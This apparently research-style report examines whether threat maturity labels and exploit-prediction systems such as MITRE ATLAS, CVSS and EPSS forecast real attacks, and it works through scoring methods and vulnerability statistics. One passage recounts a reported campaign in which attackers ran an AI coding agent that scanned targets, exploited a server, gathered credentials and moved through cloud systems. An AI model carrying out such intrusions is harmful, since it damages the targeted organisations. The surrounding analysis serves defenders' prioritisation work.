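# How well threat maturity taxonomies predict when misuse capabilities become real

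## What are threat maturity taxonomies, and how can their accuracy be judged?

A threat maturity taxonomy sorts threats into ordered stages by how close they are to real, regular use. Attacks that exist only as ideas or laboratory results are at the bottom, and attacks that criminals or hostile states carry out routinely are at the top. Security companies, public agencies and research organisations publish these taxonomies to help defenders decide which threats to deal with first. The threats discussed here are misuse capabilities, meaning seriously harmful things that a malicious person can do with a technology, such as breaking into a hospital's network or cloning a company director's voice to order a bank transfer.

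People read a stage label as a forecast even when its makers did not intend one. Someone who learns that an attack is "emerging" will expect to see more of it next year. AI companies rely on a similar expectation when they write safety policies in which a model's test performance triggers stronger safeguards, since such a policy only makes sense if the test result has some bearing on harm outside the test. These expectations could be checked against records of what happened later, but evaluators would first have to work out what each scheme predicts and agree on how to score those predictions.

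### Where the stages come from

Grading by maturity began in space engineering. NASA devised the technology readiness level (TRL) in the 1970s because researchers and mission planners disagreed about what proved that a component was ready. The scale was originally meant to measure how far a technology was from deployment in space (Heder, 2017). According to *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), a seven-level version was published in 1989 and the current nine-level version in 1995.

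NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* run from level 1, "basic principles observed and reported", to level 9, a system that has flown a successful mission. Level 3 is a proof of concept. Components work in a laboratory at level 4 and in a relevant environment at level 5, prototypes work in an operational environment at levels 6 and 7, and the finished system passes its tests at level 8. Each level has an exit criterion, a document that must exist before the technology moves up. Level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication, the middle levels require written test results, and level 9 requires mission results. The levels differ mainly in the setting where the technology has been made to work, from the bench to a realistic trial to actual use, and threat maturity taxonomies have kept that idea.

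TRM Labs' *The Rise of AI-Enabled Crime* (February 2025) applies a shorter scale to crime. The company, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools to police forces, tax authorities and banks, sorted whole types of crime by how far criminals had adopted AI. A crime type is on the *horizon* when significant AI use is possible but "has not yet been notably detected". It is *emerging* when criminals actively use AI to streamline their operations but humans still do most of the deciding and acting. It is *mature* when "AI-based activity dominates this crime type", surpasses human efforts in scale, efficiency and sophistication, and needs minimal human input. TRM Labs placed money laundering, the hacking that pays for North Korea's nuclear programme, and cybercrime by autonomous AI agents on the horizon. It rated fraud, disinformation and the production of child sexual abuse material as emerging,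 and no crime type as mature.

The "emerging" stage is very broad. A crime type moves from "horizon" to "emerging" after a few recorded cases and becomes "mature" only when machines do most of the work, so "emerging" covers both the first deepfake phone call and a trade in which half the callers are synthetic. The scale also conflates how common a practice is with how automated it is.

A taxonomy that grades misuse by autonomy can be a poor guide to maturity, because a more autonomous kind of misuse can appear in practice before a less autonomous one. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a working taxonomy from a security company, grades the malicious use of AI by autonomy alone. At the low end, a person takes a model's output, such as a phishing email, and does the rest. In the middle, the model works during the attack. At the high end, an AI agent carries out the steps towards a goal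 a human has set. The high end already has a well-documented case, but one of the methods in the middle, malware that carries its own language model inside it, is still theoretical as far as Sophos knows.

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a public catalogue of attack methods from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its entries are individual techniques rather than types of crime. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that the September 2025 release gave each technique a maturity label. *Feasible* means the technique works in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it worked in a red team exercise, where friendly testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. *Realized* means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system. At that release, the catalogue held 66 techniques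 and 46 sub-techniques.

MITRE defines maturity here as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. In the July 2026 data file, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) labels reading a target's technical blogs as only feasible, but searching repositories of unreviewed papers as demonstrated. Reading a blog is no harder than searching a repository, and attackers presumably do both every day. The lower label can only mean that the catalogue has no record of an exercise or incident in which somebody read a target's blogs. An ATLAS label is therefore a lower bound, since a technique may have progressed further without anyone recording it.

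A history of the labels would be useful. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a filter for separating emerging from mature techniques and a move to monthly releases, so the data for such a history is accumulating. However, there appears to be no published count of how many techniques have changed labels. The first seven entries in the July 2026 file have the same labels as in version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, from late 2025. Most of the seven are ways of searching public sources, so their labels are unlikely to change much.

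ATLAS is also of limited use for studying misuse because it mainly covers attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe its subject as techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems", and Sophos places attacks that use AI as a weapon at the edges of the framework. ATLAS therefore covers the poisoning of a company's training data, but mostly excludes a ransomware gang that writes its code with a chatbot. Cases like the gang's appear in ATT&CK, an older catalogue of cyberattacks in general from the same organisation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real AI-enabled attacks that the AI company Anthropic had investigated by ATT&CK technique. The October 2026 release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), add AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But ATT&CK records what attackers do and has no equivalent of ATLAS's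 maturity label, so the most careful of the three sets of stages offers rather little on attacks that use AI.

### Labels, dates and conditions

The ATLAS labels describe current evidence and are not forecasts, so a technique could stay "feasible" for thirty years without making its label wrong. A label can be wrong in other ways, for example if investigators later find that attackers had been using a "feasible" technique all along.

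An evidence label may help predict the future even if it wasn't designed to, as studies of the TRL scale suggest. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US Department of Defense programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 or higher when system development began finished practically on time and on budget. Those with less mature technologies ran 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) reports that US government auditors repeatedly named low readiness as a main cause of schedule risk in military space projects. Another study that Olechowski and colleagues cite found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and how well a programme turned out. This is compatible with the first study, because immature technology causes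 delay and assessing it does not make it more mature.

A stage can help predict what comes next, at least on average across many projects, but it is much less useful for predicting the course of any single one. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed engineers and managers at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 recurring problems with the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale. Two of these are "effort to progress" and "confidence to progress". As the research-summary site Chuniversiteit explains, a level doesn't indicate how likely a technology is to reach the next level, or how much time and resources that would take. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* that the scale has no consistent unit and that the distance between levels varies from one technology to another.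 One technology at level 4 may therefore be a year from use while another is a decade away.

Threat labels share these weaknesses, and the progress they track is also less certain and harder to observe. A component on NASA's scale has a team, a budget and a launch date, and the team reports its progress. But nobody is obliged to take an attack technique from the laboratory into the field, and those who do so hide it.

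A dated forecast is more specific than a maturity label because it gives a period within which a threat will reach a stated point. A Finnish forecast of AI-enabled hacking, for example, gave spans of years. Once the period ends, readers can check whether the forecast came true. TRM Labs' taxonomy falls somewhere between a label and a dated forecast. Its three definitions concern present evidence, but the text adds that crimes on the horizon have "high potential for disruption within the next year or two", and that maturity is likely "not far off". Readers will take these statements as predictions, but they would be hard to check.

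Other schemes set out what to do if a threat reaches a certain level, without predicting when it will. The main examples are frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Each is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. In a simplified example, if a model can give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon, the company will block such requests and guard the model against theft before releasing it. The company tests each new model against the threshold and applies these safeguards if the model reaches it.

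A rule of this form is primarily a promise that the company will apply safeguards if a model crosses the threshold. It does not predict when that will happen, but it depends on two assumptions: that the company's tests can detect whether a model has the ability, and that the ability, as worded, marks roughly the point at which attackers become more dangerous. Either may be false. If the threshold is too low, models will cross it without making attackers more dangerous, and if it is too high, people will do serious harm with models that have never reached it.

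The second of these errors is at least visible, because it leaves victims. The first is very hard to establish, because a company that finds a model over the line adds safeguards. If a year then passes without harm, the safeguards may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Dated forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. A prominent enough warning may lead banks or software makers to fix the weakness, and the forecast then looks like a false alarm.

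### Four milestones

A threat could be said to have "become real" when it first works in a laboratory, when an ordinary criminal has a useful tool for it, when it harms its first victim, or when it harms its thousandth. These events may be years apart, so this report treats them as four separate milestones. The table below lists them beside the nearest stages in the existing schemes.

| Milestone | Evidence that settles it | Nearest existing stages |
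|---|---|---|
| Shown in a test | Researchers or testers make the attack work under controlled conditions | Feasible and demonstrated in ATLAS; levels 3 to 7 for NASA |
| Measured to help a realistic user | A study compares people who have the AI model with people who have other tools | None |
| First confirmed use in a real attack | A court, police force, victim or investigator documents a case | Realized in ATLAS; level 9 for NASA; the start of emerging for TRM Labs |
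| Routine use | Attackers use the method repeatedly, across many cases | The later part of emerging for TRM Labs, whose mature stage lies beyond it |

The row with no NASA counterpart concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. A model can pass a virology exam and still give no uplift if its users get stuck on the laboratory work or could have found the same facts in a library. NASA never needed a stage for uplift because the engineers who test a rocket part also use it. Experts usually run the tests for misuse, but the people who might misuse a model are usually not experts. Capability thresholds often concern what those people could do with the model, while the available evidence comes from the experts' tests.

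Autonomous hacking shows that a threat can have a confirmed use before it becomes routine. TRM Labs labelled it as on the horizon in February 2025. In November of that year, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, which it called GTG-1002, against about thirty government and critical-infrastructure targets. This was a first confirmed use, nine months after the horizon label. Sophos describes how the attackers ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with ordinary penetration-testing tools attached. The agent scanned internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and account tokens, and moved through the victim's cloud systems. It chose what to probe next, while human operators set the strategic direction. Yet Sophos, in a text that cites work from June 2026, still calls such attacks rare in the wild.

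In February 2025, one forecaster might have expected the first confirmed case of AI hacking during 2026, while another expected routine use by the end of spring that year. The first case came earlier than the one predicted, and routine use came later than the other predicted. They could not settle whether AI hacking was "ahead of schedule" until they noticed that they had forecast different milestones. The interval between two milestones is a threat's lead time. It is perhaps the most useful quantity for a defender, because it is the time available to prepare once the earlier milestone has been observed.

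Judging accuracy also requires a rule for dating attacks, because an attack is noticed some time after it happens and publicly reported later still. Often outsiders can check only the publication date, which makes a threat seem to arrive later than it did. The bias is worst for attacks that victims prefer to keep quiet. Laboratories tend to announce their successes more promptly than intruders do, so the apparent lead time between a laboratory paper and a first attack also includes the time investigators took to find and report the attack.

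### How to mark a prediction

Judging a forecast starts with its wording. TRM Labs' sentence about crimes on the horizon gives a timeframe of "a year or two", so its deadline either passed in February 2026 or will arrive in February 2027. "High potential for disruption" is even harder to check, because potential can be high whether or not anything happens. A checkable forecast would be that by 26 February 2027, a court, a police force or a security company will have published evidence of a criminal intrusion in which an AI agent found the weakness, broke in and took credentials without a person choosing the individual steps.

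Even this forecast can be disputed. GTG-1002 fits most of the description, but its operators worked for a state, and a strict grader might not count that as crime. If the forecaster had written "hostile" instead of "criminal", the prediction would have come true more than a year before its deadline. Because one adjective can decide the result, the forecaster and the grader need to agree on its meaning before the event. Anyone who later grades an old, vague forecast should report the result under both readings.

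The next matter is the time window. Suppose a document makes ten predictions, each with a window of its own, such as "between January 2024 and December 2025". Four of the threats arrive inside their windows. Two arrive before their windows open and one arrives after its window has closed. The other three are open predictions, which means that their windows have not yet closed and nobody can mark them right or wrong. Seven cases are settled, and four of those are correct:

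accuracy among settled cases = 4/7, or about 57%

The 57% figure is provisional because three of the ten predictions are still open. The document's final accuracy will be between 40% (if all three fail) and 70% (if all three succeed).

These numbers depend on treating early arrival as an error. If the document had said "by December 2025" instead of giving a window with a start date, the two early threats would count as successes. Accuracy among settled cases would rise to 6/7, or 86%, and the limits for the whole set would become 6/10 and 9/10. Early and late errors also have different consequences, since a late threat wastes some preparation while an early one arrives before the defences are built. It is therefore better to report the two early cases and the one late case separately than as three misses.

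Predictions whose windows are still open distort accuracy scores in a less obvious way. A prediction can be marked correct as soon as the event happens, but it can be marked wrong only when its window closes. If ten predictions all say "within three years" and two have come true after one year, the settled record is two out of two, a perfect score that even a very poor forecaster would get. Accuracy among settled cases is a fair measure only once most windows have closed. Until then, the upper and lower limits on accuracy are more trustworthy than the percentage. A prediction is a miss if its window closes without the event, but the threat may still appear years later, so "not so far" describes such a case better than "never".

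Checking a list of predictions also cannot reveal threats that the list omits. Sophos reports a June 2026 finding by Anthropic that the behaviour that distinguished the most capable attackers, such as an AI system directing a whole chain of attack steps, had no entry of its own in ATT&CK. Evaluators can find such omissions by also starting from attacks that happened and counting how many of them anyone had predicted.

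How impressive a given accuracy is depends on the base rate, which is how often an event happens across all comparable cases. If five of a hundred proposed attack methods see real use within a year, a forecaster who says "no" to every one is right 95% of the time but gives defenders no help in identifying the five. Saying "yes" to every one would catch all five, but with 95 false alarms. A forecast is useful only if it does better than one based on the base rate alone.

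The same comparison can also test labels that contain no forecast. An evaluator takes the techniques that were labelled feasible or demonstrated on some past date and counts how many in each group were realized within two years. If 4 in 100 feasible techniques and 20 in 100 demonstrated ones were realized, the label separates them well, because the demonstrated techniques were five times as likely to see real use. If both figures are 10 in 100, the label doesn't help predict real use, even if it described the evidence accurately. In the first case, a defender who prepared for all 100 demonstrated techniques would still have prepared for 80 that went unused in those two years. Such comparisons are practical for software flaws, which are numerous and often carry labels for the maturity of their exploits (code or methods that take advantage of a flaw). There are so few biological attacks that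 choosing a base rate is partly a judgement about which cases are comparable.

Where forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of settled predictions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened as predicted and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. A forecaster who gives every prediction a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

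A forecaster who gave each of the seven settled cases above a 70% chance would have a squared error of 0.09 on each of the four that came true and 0.49 on each of the three that did not. The total is 1.83, an average of 0.261, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every case 50%. A second forecaster who gave 80% to the four that came true and 40% to the other three would have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.16, for a total of 0.64 and an average of 0.091. A count of right and wrong claims would be the same for both forecasters, because both were assigning probabilities to the same document's seven claims.

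Like accuracy, a raw Brier score should be reported alongside the base rate. In the example of the hundred attack methods, the forecaster who says "no" to everything scores 0.05, which looks excellent only because the event is rare. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of their Brier score to the score from forecasting the base rate every time. For the seven cases, forecasting the base rate of 4/7 every time scores 0.245. The forecaster with the 80% and 40% estimates then has a skill score of 0.63, and the one who said 70% to everything has a skill score of −0.07. The comparison is a little unfair to both of them, because nobody could have known the 4/7 figure beforehand. A base rate from earlier cases, where there are any, would be a better reference.

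With only seven predictions, one different outcome could change any of these figures a lot. If one of the four successes had been a failure, the better forecaster's Brier score would have nearly doubled, from 0.091 to 0.177, even though her forecasts were the same.

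## Where there are thousands of cases, does a working exploit predict real attacks?

Evaluators can check maturity labels against thousands of outcomes only for software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list numbers each publicly disclosed flaw, and security companies and public agencies record which ones attackers use. By mid-November 2026, the year's list had passed 100,000 entries, more than double the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, by the security company VulnCheck's count, researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

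No organisation can fix every flaw on such a list. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which companies fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Defenders therefore want to know which flaws attackers will use. A working exploit is a good clue when it is reliable and easy to run. But attackers ignore most flaws that have published exploit code, as far as anyone can tell, and many attacks begin before any exploit is public.

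### The labels

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry's standard measure of severity. It turns a flaw's properties, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a base score from 0 to 10. Version 3 adds an optional rating for the maturity of exploit code, with four levels:

- *Unproven*: no exploit code exists, or the exploit is theoretical.
- *Proof of concept*: code exists, but it doesn't work in every situation and a skilled attacker may have to change it substantially.
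- *Functional*: the code works in most situations where the flaw is present.
- *High*: the code works every time or spreads by itself, or anyone can trigger the flaw by hand from widely published details.

Version 4 has three levels and gives more weight to what attackers do. A flaw is rated *attacked* if someone has reported an attempt to exploit it, or if a toolkit exists that makes exploiting it easy. It is rated *proof of concept* if exploit code is public but analysts know of no attempts and no toolkit, and *unreported* if they know of no public exploit code, attempts or toolkit.

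The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). One of its four inputs is the state of exploitation, which *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes as having three levels. *None* means no evidence of exploitation and no public proof of concept. *Public proof of concept* means that code is on the web or the method is well known. *Active* means reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw. Because *active* records a use that has already been confirmed, only the two lower levels can be tested as forecasts of first confirmed use.

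Testing whether CVSS maturity ratings predict attacks requires an archive of old ratings, and no large public one exists. The US National Vulnerability Database distributes base scores but not maturity ratings, which each organisation has to work out for itself. Researchers have instead matched collections of exploit code with records of attacks to test whether the availability of exploit code, which the ratings describe, predicts attacks.

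### Exploit code and later attacks

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws over six years, or 4.2%. When an exploit was published, the median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91 days, so most flaws that reach the proof-of-concept stage do so almost at once, while a few take much longer. The study does not show whether anyone used these exploits in attacks.

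In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci studied attacks directly, using the case-control design that linked smoking to lung cancer. Their cases were flaws for which the security company Symantec had recorded attacks. They compared these with flaws from the national database, a public archive of exploit code and exploit kits sold on black markets, controlling for the software, the year and the kind of damage. In their 2014 version, fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. A proof of concept was a significantly better sign of attacks, and an exploit on the black market was the best. This order makes sense because people buy exploits to use them, while a researcher may publish a proof of concept only to show that a flaw is real.

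Severity scores predicted attacks slightly better in other data. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) includes a sample of 6,550 flaws, of which attackers had exploited 276, or 4.2%. Among the 1,652 flaws with a CVSS score of 8 or more, the share was 8.2%. That is roughly double the overall rate, but more than nine in ten of these high-scoring flaws were false alarms.

More recent counts suggest that published exploit code alone is also a rather weak sign of real attacks. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. By the end of the year, attackers were known to have used 422 of that year's flaws, about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Even if all 422 had published exploits, they would make up only 4% of the flaws with exploit code. The true figure is probably lower, since about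 a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

Part of the problem is that much of this code does not work. VulnCheck (2026), in its summary of the same data, describes much of the AI-generated proof-of-concept code as non-functional or fake. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that the most common reason the company's reviewers reject a code repository is that it contains no exploit code. Anyone who labels a flaw "proof of concept" after a quick web search will now often mistake fake or non-working code for a real exploit.

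It helps to separate functional exploits from weak ones. Octavian Suciu and colleagues, in *Expected Exploitability* (2021), used technical write-ups and proof-of-concept code to predict which flaws would get a functional exploit. In a set of 103,137 flaws, 86% of those the method picked out did get one, compared with 49% for existing measures. The method predicts progress from one kind of exploit to a better one, but not whether anyone will use it in an attack.

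The most direct evidence on working exploits comes from Metasploit, a toolkit that packages ready-made exploits for security testers. Jacobs and colleagues took the flaws that had a Metasploit module on 1 December 2022 and checked for attacks over the next 30 days. Sensors detected attempts to exploit 60.5% of them. The rate for all published flaws was about 4%, roughly a fifteenth as high. Part of this association may exist because Metasploit's contributors prefer flaws that criminals already use. Only 14.9% of the flaws attacked that month had a module, so using modules to predict attacks would have missed most of them.

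The 60.5% from Jacobs and colleagues and VulnCheck's 4% for 2025 flaws with exploit code are not directly comparable. Jacobs and colleagues counted all attempts, including failed ones, against flaws of any age, while VulnCheck counted only confirmed exploitation of flaws from one year. These differences could explain part of the gap, though the quality of the exploits probably matters too.

### How the Exploit Prediction Scoring System works

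The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses probabilities instead of stages. Every day it gives each flaw on the CVE list a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores.

Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version, which uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, the software's maker, the type of weakness, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code is on Metasploit, GitHub or the archive Exploit-DB. The outcome data come from sensors that four organisations run around the world, which recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 flaws (6.4%) between July 2016 and December 2022. The machine-learning model is a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. The researchers trained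 it on data up to October 2022 and tested it on attacks that December.

They judge a patching strategy by two ratios:

efficiency = attacked flaws that the strategy flags / all flaws that it flags

coverage = attacked flaws that the strategy flags / all attacked flaws

If a team repairs 100 flaws and attackers target 60 of them, its efficiency is 60%. If attackers target 150 flaws in all, its coverage is 40%. A team can always raise coverage by repairing more flaws, but its efficiency usually falls.

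Repairing every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 0.36 would have meant repairing 3.5% of all flaws. Of those, 78.5% were attacked (the efficiency), and they made up 67.8% of all attacked flaws (the coverage). The best comparable cut-off for CVSS base scores had an efficiency of 6.5% and a coverage of 32.3%. To cover about 82% of the attacked flaws, a team would have had to repair 58.1% of all flaws by CVSS score but only 7.3% by EPSS. EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162, compared with 0.039 for giving every flaw the base rate of about 4%, so its skill score is nearly 0.6.

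These numbers may greatly overstate how well EPSS predicts a flaw's first attack. Sensors detected attempts to exploit almost 8,000 different flaws in December 2022, but only about 2,100 new flaws appeared each month that year. Most of the targets must have been older flaws. Attackers had probably been using many of them for years, and it is fairly easy to predict that they will continue.

Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems, including CVSS, SSVC and EPSS, on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. They also found that fewer than 20% of the flaws they examined in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS before CISA added them. The researchers conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation, but 0.5 is a high cut-off for a rare event. If the usual chance of exploitation is 1%, a score of 0.1 is already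 a useful warning. More worryingly, agreement among the four systems was barely better than chance, so a team's choice of system largely determines which flaws it fixes first.

### The 1.4% figure and the base-rate problem

Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculated VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws added to the company's KEV catalogue in the first half of 2026 by the number of flaws published in the same months. Many of the 495 were published earlier, so 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue, of which 422 had 2025 CVE numbers. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives 48,150 as the number of flaws published that year. The same calculation for 2025 therefore gives 1.8%, while the share of that year's flaws exploited by December is 0.9%.

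The ratio of newly exploited flaws to published flaws peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% for the first half of 2025. It then fell to 1.4% because published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10%. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which adds published flaws without adding attacks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not calculate this ratio.

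Cornelißen reports 1,363 newly exploited flaws and 100,222 published ones as of 13 November 2026, so the ratio was still about 1.4%. If VulnCheck counted the same way all year, its catalogue grew by about 80 flaws a month up to June and by more than 190 a month afterwards. A defender who watched only the percentage would have missed this faster growth.

As a base rate, 1.4% means that even a good warning sign will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that attackers exploit 140 of 10,000 flaws, and that a label catches 80% of those 140 but also flags 5% of the other 9,860:

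attacked flaws flagged = 140 × 0.80 = 112

other flaws flagged = 9,860 × 0.05 = 493

efficiency = 112 / (112 + 493) = 18.5%

More than four in five flagged flaws are false alarms, even though both of the label's rates make it look accurate. The same calculation can be done with measured rates, using results from Jacobs and colleagues. About 4% of flaws were under attack in their test month, and that figure makes it possible to work out how often each sign flagged flaws that were not under attack. The table applies those rates to 10,000 flaws, of which 140 are exploited.

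| Warning sign | Attacked flaws it catches | Other flaws it flags | Total flagged | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented label | 80% | 5% | 605 | 18.5% |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 82% | 57% | about 5,740 | 2% |
| EPSS score of 0.088 or more | 82% | 4.1% | about 520 | 22% |
| Metasploit module | 15% | 0.4% | about 60 | 34% |

The same EPSS cut-off had an efficiency of about 45% at the 4% base rate of December 2022. It drops to 22% here only because attacks are rarer. The real figure for 2026 could be higher or lower, since the calculation assumes that each sign works as well on the many new flaws as it did on older ones. If many of the new flaws are minor bugs in obscure programs, EPSS may give them low scores and raise fewer false alarms.

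Practitioners combine several signs to improve on any single one. Cornelißen describes a CISA directive of June 2026 that sets repair deadlines for US federal agencies based on four facts: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives. In the worst case, the agency has three days to make the repair. Only the KEV entry concerns what attackers have already done, while automation and control concern what an attacker could do, and reachability concerns the defender's network.

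### How soon attacks follow

When attackers do exploit a flaw, they often start within days of its publication. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of them, two to seven days after for another 27%, and eight to 30 days after for 22%. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average of three days from disclosure to attack for 43 severe flaws that the security company Rapid7 followed, all newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026.

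VulnCheck's median is far longer, although it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Its catalogue includes old flaws for which evidence of exploitation emerges months or years later, while Rapid7's sample is small and limited to severe flaws. Garrity also found that about 23% of the flaws newly listed in early 2026 had been exploited on or before the day of publication. The number exploited within 31 days held steady at roughly 200 per half-year, so the shorter median does not show that attackers were quickly exploiting many more new flaws.

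These times describe only flaws that somebody attacked, and reports sometimes omit that condition. CrowdStrike, another security company, studied attacks that followed the release of a public proof of concept. Among the flaws it saw exploited, attackers struck 91% within 48 hours, according to *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026). *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) instead applied the 91% to all flaws with public proof-of-concept code. At that rate, there would have been about 9,500 attacked flaws in 2025, but VulnCheck knew of 422.

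Publishing an exploit may also bring attacks forward. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) analysed 473 exploited flaws from 2019. The institute reports that attacks began 47 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. Researchers may be more inclined to publish early when a flaw is already drawing attention, so the code may not have caused the whole difference. Where it did bring attacks forward, the publication that earned the flaw its "proof of concept" label also made the attack more likely.

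### Attacks that nobody recorded

All these rates depend on who was looking for attacks. VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real computers with known flaws that it leaves exposed to attackers. It counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Its decoys recorded attacks on 61 of them, and CISA's catalogue contained only 12 of those 61. In November the company placed decoys running OpenEMR, a free system for medical records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days on eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue by 4 December. Google's analysts counted 127 exploited flaws for 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*), about a seventh as many as VulnCheck added that year.

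Missing attacks make warning signs look less efficient than they are, because some apparent false alarms are real attacks that nobody saw. Missing attacks can also make the signs look better than they are. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most of their sensors recognise only attacks that have a detection rule. Rules are presumably easier to write when exploit code is public, so attacks on those flaws are more likely to enter the data. A quiet attack with a private exploit goes unrecorded, so the data omit a case where the label failed. The sensors also cannot distinguish researchers' probes from criminals' attacks, although Jacobs and colleagues doubt that probes make up much of the total.

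### From software flaws to rarer threats

The base-rate arithmetic applies to any threat. In the worked example, the label flags 80% of attacked flaws and 5% of the others, so a flagged flaw has an 18.5% chance of attack, compared with 1.4% for all flaws. If only one threat in a thousand ever became real, a threat flagged by an equally accurate label would have a 1.6% chance of becoming real. Preparing may still be worthwhile if the harm would be great enough, but the defender should expect to prepare for about 60 threats that never become real for each one that does.

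Estimates of the two rates are imprecise when there are few attacks. If a field has had three attacks and a label flagged two of them beforehand, the label's catch rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. By contrast, the EPSS researchers had data on thousands of flaws that were attacked in a single month.

The difference between Metasploit modules and ordinary proofs of concept probably carries over to other kinds of misuse, at least in direction. An attack that an expert has pulled off once is a weaker warning than one that less skilled people can repeat. The short lead times are less likely to carry over. Attackers can copy an exploit for nothing, try it on thousands of servers in an afternoon and lose little when it fails. A biological attack takes materials and laboratory skill, and a fraud needs a victim who believes the story and a way to collect the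 money. Those fields also lack anything like a worldwide network of sensors, so a failed attempt may leave no record.

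## Which long-predicted attacks came late or never came?

Long before modern AI, experts predicted mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons and with computers. Most of their deadlines have passed, and neither kind of attack has happened on the scale they described. Armed drones arrived after more than a decade of warnings, and hundreds of armed groups then adopted them within a few years. Because there are so few cases, any judgment of these forecasts depends heavily on their exact wording and on the probabilities the experts gave.

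### Forecasts of biological terrorism

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons. He received 85 replies and published the results that June in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten, and used nearly the same words to ask about a chemical attack. He also asked about an attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, and about a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material, affecting a major portion of a city.

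| Attack | Within 5 years: median (mean) | Within 10 years: median (mean) | Outcome by mid-2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) | Did not happen |
| Chemical | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) | Depends on the reading |
| Nuclear | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) | Did not happen |
| Dirty bomb | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) | Did not happen |

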